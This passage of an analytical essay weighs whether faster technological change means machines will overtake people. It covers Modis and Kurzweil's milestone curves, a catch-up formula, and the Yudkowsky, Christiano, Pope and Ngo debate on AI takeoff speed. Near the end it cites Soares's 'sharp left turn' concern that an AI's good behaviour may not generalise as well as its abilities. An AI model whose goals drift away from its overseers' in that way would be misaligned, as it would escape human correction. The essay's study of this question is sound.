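
Kurzweil used Modis's list of milestones, but Modis drew the opposite conclusion from it. He inferred complexity from the spacing of the milestones, taking a shorter gap to mean a larger increase. He then fitted both an exponential curve and a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve that a new gene follows as it spreads through a population.

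An S-curve, such as the logistic, is hard to recognise from its early part. If a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year, it reaches 32 after five years and 1,024 after ten. The logistic version with a ceiling of 1,000 reaches 31 after five years but only about 506 after ten. Modis preferred the logistic curve because of the quality of the fit and common sense. His curve implied that complexity was already growing as fast as it ever would.

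Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but argues that a new technology takes over as the old one levels off, as happened when computers moved from relays to vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. In *there will be no singularity extended* (2011), Modis answered that slow periods separate one S-curve from the next. Kurzweil's record of computing fits poorly with this, since the doubling time shortened across those changes, but it covers only one unusually fast technology.

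In an update to *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis has since reported that none of the milestones the exponential curve predicted for 2008, 2015 and 2018 had appeared. The logistic curve predicted the next one around 2033. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) then counted AI as a milestone comparable to the Internet and put the next around 2050 to 2052. If AI counts, it came too late for the exponential dates and too early for the logistic one. This test depends on deciding what counts as a milestone, which Modis finds as difficult as Kurzweil does.

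### Turney's tests

Turney also believed that evolution was accelerating, but he wanted evidence that didn't require counting innovations. He expected acceleration because of evolvability, the capacity to evolve. Of two equally fit animals, the more evolvable is the one whose fittest offspring is likely to be fitter than the other's.

Turney simulated 2,000 individuals, each with 50 bits that determined its fitness and 50 more that controlled whether those bits could mutate. Fitness depended on matching a target string, and the program randomly altered a tenth of the target after every 8,000 births. The control bits had no direct effect on fitness, but the share of bits free to mutate rose from about half to 95% over five million births because individuals whose bits could change had descendants that kept up with the target. The population's fitness gains between target changes also grew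 during the run. Turney noted that this works only if the environment changes neither too slowly nor too quickly, so the simulation shows that evolution can accelerate but doesn't establish that it has done so.

For the fossil record he proposed three checks. If evolution is accelerating,

- life should have spread into empty territory faster and faster,
- recovery from mass extinctions and other catastrophes should have become quicker, and
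- species should last for less time on average, because newer ones replace them sooner.

The last of these is a bold prediction, since several of McShea's eight trends imply that species should last longer. A well-known result already pointed that way. In 1982 David Raup and Jack Sepkoski reported that, apart from mass extinctions, the rate at which families of marine animals died out had fallen since the Cambrian. But families are much larger groups than species, so this doesn't establish whether species last longer.

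Turney suggested a similar check for technology, asking whether products become obsolete sooner than they used to. He saw two difficulties. Technologies don't form species, so it is hard to say when one has died out, and a growing population has more inventors, which would quicken the pace even if each inventor were no more productive. A third difficulty is that faster obsolescence may not be progress. If a phone stops working properly after three years because its maker no longer updates the software, that would count as evidence of faster evolution, though the owner might not consider it an improvement.

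## From faster change to machines overtaking people

To predict when machines would overtake people, a forecaster would need a fair scale for comparing them, which Moravec tried to provide with computing power. The forecaster would also need to know how far ahead people are on that scale and how fast machines and people are each improving. Human evolution is so slow that it barely affects the answer. The date depends on the size of the gap, the choice of scale, and whether machines keep improving long enough to close the gap.

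### How long it takes to catch up

If people and machines both improve by a steady percentage each year, machines catch up after a time

T = ln(gap) / (machine rate − human rate)

The gap is the starting ratio of human to machine ability. Each rate is the yearly rise in the natural logarithm of ability, and multiplying it by a million converts it to darwins.

Suppose people start a million times ahead and machines double their ability every 18 months, the rate that Hawking gave the Financial Times for computer speed and memory. The natural logarithm of a million is 13.8, and machine ability grows at a continuous rate of 0.462 a year (ln 2 ÷ 1.5). If human ability stays the same, machines catch up in 29.9 years (13.8 ÷ 0.462).

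Now suppose human ability grows at 0.37 darwins, the rate for our ancestors' brain volume. Machines then need about 13 more minutes. Ability may have grown faster than brain volume, but even at a thousand times that rate, human evolution would delay the machines by only 9 days. Other changes to the example matter far more:

| Change to the example | Time until machines catch up |
|---|---|
| Human ability stays the same | 29.9 years |
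| Human ability grows at 0.37 darwins | 13 minutes longer |
| Human ability grows at 370 darwins | 9 days longer |
| People start only a thousand times ahead | 15 years |
| People start a billion times ahead | 45 years |
| Machines double every two years | 40 years |
| Machines improve as slowly as electric cookers, doubling every 35 years | about 700 years |
| Machines stop improving after 20 years | never |

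In the last case, machines end up about 10,000 times better than they were at the start, but people are still about 100 times ahead.

Nobody knows the real gap to within five years' worth of progress, let alone 13 minutes' worth. The estimate of the brain's computing power that Dooling took from Kurzweil, 10 petaflops, is 100 times Moravec's, and that difference alone moves the date when machines overtake people by about 10 years. For human improvement to delay that date by 10 years, human ability would have to grow by about 12% a year, doubling every six years. So premise 1, that human biology changes slowly, is true but gives almost no support to the conclusion that machines will overtake people.

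The date when machines overtake people also depends on which ability is measured, since computers had overtaken people at arithmetic by the 1950s. There is no fixed amount of computing power at which machines match people, because better algorithms get more ability out of the same hardware. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) called it pointless to predict AI by drawing graphs of Moore's law.

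Suppose that every nine months, better algorithms halve the computing power a task requires, as in one estimate for image recognition. If hardware still doubles in power every 18 months, the two rates add up and the 30 years shrink to 10.

### Whether machines will keep improving

Premise 5 is that the technological rate will continue. In the example, machines need about 20 consecutive doublings to catch up. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, objected that people arrive at the Singularity by following the idea of exponential growth to its logical conclusion. He called the resulting story sweeping, dramatic, simple and wrong.

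For machines to overtake people, though, a trend only has to last until the gap has closed. Suppose two technologies follow S-curves and at first double in ability every 18 months. One levels off at ten times human ability and the other at a tenth of it. After 20 years, the first is about 10,300 times better than at the start and the second about 9,400 times better, a difference that measurement error could easily hide. Yet only the first ever overtakes people, after 30 years. Knowing that every S-curve eventually flattens is therefore little help without an estimate of the level at which it does.

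Past doublings also took more and more work, so the steady pace of Moore's law depended on a fast-growing workforce. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020), estimated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Spread over some 40 years, that is about 14% more researchers for each two-year doubling. If the number of researchers had stayed the same, and each doubling had taken 14% longer than the one before, the 20 doublings in the example would take about 140 years instead of 30.

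AI might supply the extra researchers. As a teenager, Yudkowsky used to ask what would happen to Moore's law once computers did the research. He later lost interest in the question because he expected better algorithms to matter more and new chip factories to take too long. He also pointed out that faster thinking helps some fields much more than others. Mathematicians depend almost entirely on how fast they can think, but astronomers who thought twice as fast would still have to wait for telescope time. AI research falls in between, because its experiments need time on expensive computers.

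Growth can also speed up with no sign of it in the past trend. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron in the pile of uranium and graphite led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the radiation doubled every two minutes. It rose so slowly only because 0.6% of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If the undelayed neutrons alone had produced that ratio, the radiation would have doubled every tenth of a second.

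Someone who kept adding uranium and watched only the graph could have set off a runaway reaction without expecting it. Fermi avoided this because he understood what the atoms were doing and could calculate what would happen. Yudkowsky adds that nobody understands intelligence well enough to make a similar calculation for AI, and he doesn't claim that AI will behave like uranium. But the example shows why a smooth graph of past growth is weak evidence about the future in either direction.

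People also choose how fast technology develops. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, for companies to coordinate the pace of progress, and for countries to cooperate. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needed pacing. President Trump disagreed, and said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI* (2026).

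By then OpenAI had already paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Pausing one kind of training doesn't stop all progress, but if it did, a two-week pause would delay the machines in the example more than a thousandfold speedup in human brain evolution would. Whatever comes of Amodei's proposals, the future rate depends partly on decisions that companies and governments have yet to make, which past trends can't reflect.

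### Dooling's thirty-year window

Penguin Random House gave a window of 2015 to 2045 for AI to surpass human intelligence, counting from the publication of Dooling's book.

Its far end, 2045, matches one of Kurzweil's dates. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), Kurzweil has repeatedly said that an AI will be able to do everything a human can do by 2029. By 2045, he expects people to have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with AI. In the 2045 forecast, people keep up with machines by merging with them, so it is an odd date to use for when machines overtake people. In 2010 Kurzweil rated his forecasts as 86% accurate, though some independent estimates are much lower.

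Dooling expected a computer to match Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's speed, 10 petaflops, between 2013 and 2015. Japan's K computer passed that speed in November 2011, according to the Top500 ranking of supercomputers. It ran scientific simulations, and nobody suggested that it was as intelligent as a person, so Dooling was right to suspect a gap between computing power and intelligence.

The forecast about intelligence is harder to judge because the publisher didn't say what would count. AI systems now do better than nearly everyone on some very hard tests. When Epoch AI released the most difficult tier of its FrontierMath problems in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of them. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

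Open-ended work has proved harder. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026), AI agents worked on unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Those agents used an older model than Astra, so a repeat might turn out differently.

Dooling's forecast came true in the first half of its window if surpassing human intelligence means beating most people on written tests. The forecast is still unresolved if it means doing everything that skilled people can do, and forecasters disagree widely about when that will happen. Two sources of predictions are the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which surveyed AI experts and people with a strong record of accurate predictions, and Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions.

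| Forecast | Expected date |
|---|---|
| "Weakly general AI" (Metaculus users, July 2026) | August 2028 |
| AI that can do everything a human can (Kurzweil) | by 2029 |
| "First general AI system" (Metaculus users, July 2026) | October 2032 |
| AI better than a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical job (superforecasters, June 2026) | 2047 |
| The same (experts, June 2026) | 2050 |

The last two dates apply only if such an AI arrives before 2100, and the experts' median chance of that was 80%. An expert who held both median views would give such an AI about a 40% chance of arriving by 2050, so Dooling's window could easily end first. But the Forecasting Research Institute says recent test results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The dates also differ partly because the forecasts use different definitions of AI. A system could count as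 "weakly general" long before it was better than top professionals at every desk job.

Three of the five dates in the table fall within a thirty-year window, which is wide enough to be hard to miss. All five fall within one human generation of 2026, so the forecasts don't depend on how fast human genes are changing.

### Whether people can keep up

In the week that Hawking told the Financial Times that people couldn't compete with computers, he showed an audience his new communication system, which let him speak and write twice as fast as before. Intel and a British start-up had designed the system, and the improvement required no change in his genes.

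People have always adapted mainly through learning, tools and institutions. In *Being Analog*, a chapter of his 1998 book *The Invisible Computer*, the design researcher Donald Norman describes writing and mathematical notation as tools that make people smarter, because each generation can start from what earlier ones worked out. He argues that for most of history people and their tools changed together at a pace that suited people. Children could watch a craft, take its tools apart and hope to improve them.

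Norman doubts that this still works. The more knowledge people accumulate, the more each new generation has to learn. A few years of schooling were once enough, then high school, then college, and now "no amount of education is sufficient". Scientists can't keep up with their own fields, so they specialise, and then few people can connect the specialties. Electronics add to the problem because nobody can learn how a chip works by taking it apart. Software also lacks the physical constraints that make one hammer work much like another, so two similar programs may work in contradictory ways.

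Dooling's 2008 book *Rapture for the Geeks* tells readers who don't want to become obsolete to learn some programming languages, according to Joe Fulton's review for the Theosophical Society. Eighteen years later, Anthropic's Claude was writing most of the company's code. Programming was worth learning in 2008, but a skill can now lose much of its value within one career.

Some of what Norman describes is a fault in the machines, though, and engineers can fix it. He complains that people have had to adapt to rigid, precise machines, and wants designers to adapt the machines to people instead. Chatbots make powerful technology easier to use, even if no easier to understand, because users can now ask for help in ordinary language and make small errors that used to stop a computer.

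Institutions are slow too, but that slows the machines' effects as well as people's responses. In a discussion with Christiano about the pace of AI, Yudkowsky remarked that researchers could already design a vaccine in a day and that bureaucracy took up most of the remaining time, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change little (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He also thought that governments' slow response to Covid was a bad sign for how they would respond to AI. Both observations seem fair. Regulators who take years to approve a product give society time to adjust to it, but they may take just as long to notice a new danger.

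How far people fall behind also depends on what they are trying to keep up with. To match the ability of the machines in the example, people would have to double their own ability every 18 months, and no school or tool has come close to that. They need much less to direct the machines, only enough understanding to set the machines' goals and notice when something goes wrong. Drivers, for example, direct cars that move faster than they can run. Nobody knows whether people could also direct machines that outthink them, and the slow pace of genetic change isn't enough to answer that question.

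### The jump from apes to humans

The rate-of-change argument is based on human evolution being slow, but another argument about AI starts from how quickly human abilities evolved. Our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees several million years ago, which is recent in the history of life. Human brains are only about four times as large as chimpanzees' brains, yet people have landed on the Moon. If a modest change in design can bring such a large gain in ability, AI might jump from well below human level to well above it with little warning.

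In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares predicts a "sharp left turn", in which an AI suddenly becomes good at many things that its training never covered. He points out that people reached the Moon without first going through generations of selection for rocket engineering. As evidence of a sharp turn in the past, he cites measures such as airspeed, altitude and cargo weight, on which people far outperform every other animal. He mainly fears that an AI's good behaviour won't carry over to new situations as well as its abilities do.

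People set those records using machines. People with brains much like ours lived for well over 100,000 years before anyone flew an aeroplane, so the sudden rise in airspeed came long after the change in brains. The examples are good evidence that abilities can rise suddenly, but not that a better brain alone caused the rise.

Yudkowsky's version of the argument concerns the energy the brain uses, which is about 20% of the body's total. If a mutation let the brain do the same work with 19%, and extra thinking brought little benefit, natural selection would favour a smaller brain that used less energy. But our ancestors' brains grew, so Yudkowsky infers that improvements in design made additional brain tissue more valuable. He compares this with efficient light bulbs, which can lead people to spend more on lighting because light has become so cheap.

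He concludes that greater intelligence did not require exponentially more hardware, which counts against the view that AI progress must soon run into sharply diminishing returns. But he admits that the fossil record gives almost no figures. Difficult births may have limited the size of human heads, and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours. He also measures benefits in survival and offspring, and a small improvement in thinking could bring many more offspring without making anyone much better at science.

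### What natural selection favoured

The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied to the ape-to-human argument in 2018, and Richard Ngo quotes him at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020). Christiano argued that natural selection did not favour chimpanzees for making technology, doing science or accumulating culture, so simple changes might have made them much better at all three. Human ancestors made a sudden leap when selection began to favour such changes. Selection also acts mostly on individuals, who gain little from passing their knowledge to the next generation, even if their group gains a great deal.

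AI developers, by contrast, look for useful abilities from the start. If a simple change makes a system much more useful, they will want to adopt it as soon as they find it, so fewer easy gains should go unused. Christiano therefore expected AI to become useful fairly smoothly, though according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he still gave a fast jump about a one-in-three chance.

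In the 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky accepted that the curve should look somewhat different when developers aim for general ability. But natural selection works by adding genes, he argued, and few of them separate people from chimpanzees. If those few genes opened up so many fields at once, he reasoned, small design changes with very wide effects must exist, and AI developers could come across one too. He also complained that Christiano treated smooth progress as the default without explaining the human leap well enough to predict what would happen under different conditions.

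Yudkowsky is right that the human case shows such a leap is possible. Whether it is likely in AI depends on when developers find the important changes. Ngo doubts that they will find them all promptly. Neural networks are now the basis of nearly all leading AI, but researchers neglected them for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in *Perceptrons*. A late discovery may have a larger effect, because developers can apply it at once with far more computing power than they would have had earlier.

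Ngo gave a 50% chance that simple changes would have made animals much better at culture, but only a 30% chance that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement to AI. He said both claims are very hard to define precisely. The second would be false if people missed a single improvement for a while, but progress could still be fairly smooth if developers missed a few.

### What culture added

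Quintin Pope (2023), in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, attributes the human leap to culture. Animals learn throughout their lives but pass only their genes to the next generation, while people also pass on some of what they have learned.

Pope estimates that culture accumulates information about 100,000 times faster than genes do, even if only one brain update in 10,000 survives in the culture. The estimate assumes that a brain updates itself twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one update. The figure is very rough because a brain's update and a round of selection are different kinds of step. The pots and arrowheads Perreault studied changed only about 40 times as much per generation as animals did, though he measured their size and not the knowledge that went into them.

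On this account, human ancestors already had brains that learned quickly, and culture removed the bottleneck that had kept what they learned from accumulating. Pope argues that AI has no comparable bottleneck. Developers put most of their computing power into training one large model, rather than training millions of small models for a lifetime each and then deleting them all after one slight adjustment to the design. They usually train each new model from scratch, but each takes so much more computing power than the last that little is wasted. If every model takes ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together take only a ninth as much as the newest one.

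Pope overstates the difference between humans and other animals, because chimpanzees also learn from one another and have local traditions. He still needs to explain why human culture kept accumulating. Ngo describes research by Lewis and Laland which suggests that the main reason is accurate copying. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill passes through an average of 10 people before someone gets it wrong. At 95%, it passes through 20. A modest improvement in copying can therefore make culture far more useful, and once again a small change in the brain would have had a very large effect. Pope may be right that culture explains most of human progress, but he hasn't ruled out the kind of threshold that worries Yudkowsky.

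Yudkowsky had considered a similar objection in 2013, that if humanity's great advantage came from being able to accumulate knowledge at all, AI can't gain that advantage a second time. He replied that people may have only barely gained this ability. They share knowledge slowly and imperfectly, while AI systems could copy whole skills to each other and run thousands of copies of the best thinker.

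He then raised an objection to his own reply, that going from no accumulation to a little may matter far more than going from a little to a lot. He answered that the printing press only improved on writing, yet seems to have transformed society more than writing did. He also found it hard to believe that such a young species had already passed every important threshold.

Pope goes further, concluding that evolution should play no part in forecasts of AI. He compares evolution to a car company that uses landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers would learn nothing from its exploding cars. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that by this standard people would have to reject nearly every argument from past cases, since the causes are never quite the same. A rejoinder to Mowshowitz argues that when the causes are entirely different, a superficial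 similarity doesn't justify any inference.

The rejoinder is sound as a general rule, but here the causes overlap. Brains and neural networks both learn from experience, and people and AI systems can both build on what others have learned. Evolution offers only one case, which people can explain in several ways, so it deserves little weight as evidence about AI, though not quite zero.

Pope thinks AI could still advance very quickly, either by contributing to AI research or by seeking out new training data to improve its own skills. He expects this advance to be less abrupt than the human one and easier to study as it happens. So far, Epoch AI's index has risen steadily since 2024, which looks more like Christiano's prediction than Soares's, even though scores on single tests such as FrontierMath have jumped. But Soares places the sharp turn in the future and expects little new evidence of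 it beforehand, so a few steady years are only weak evidence against his view.

Christiano and Yudkowsky both expect machines to overtake people, but they disagree about how much warning people will get. Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, quoted in the 2021 discussion, is that the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, several times faster than the world economy grows now.
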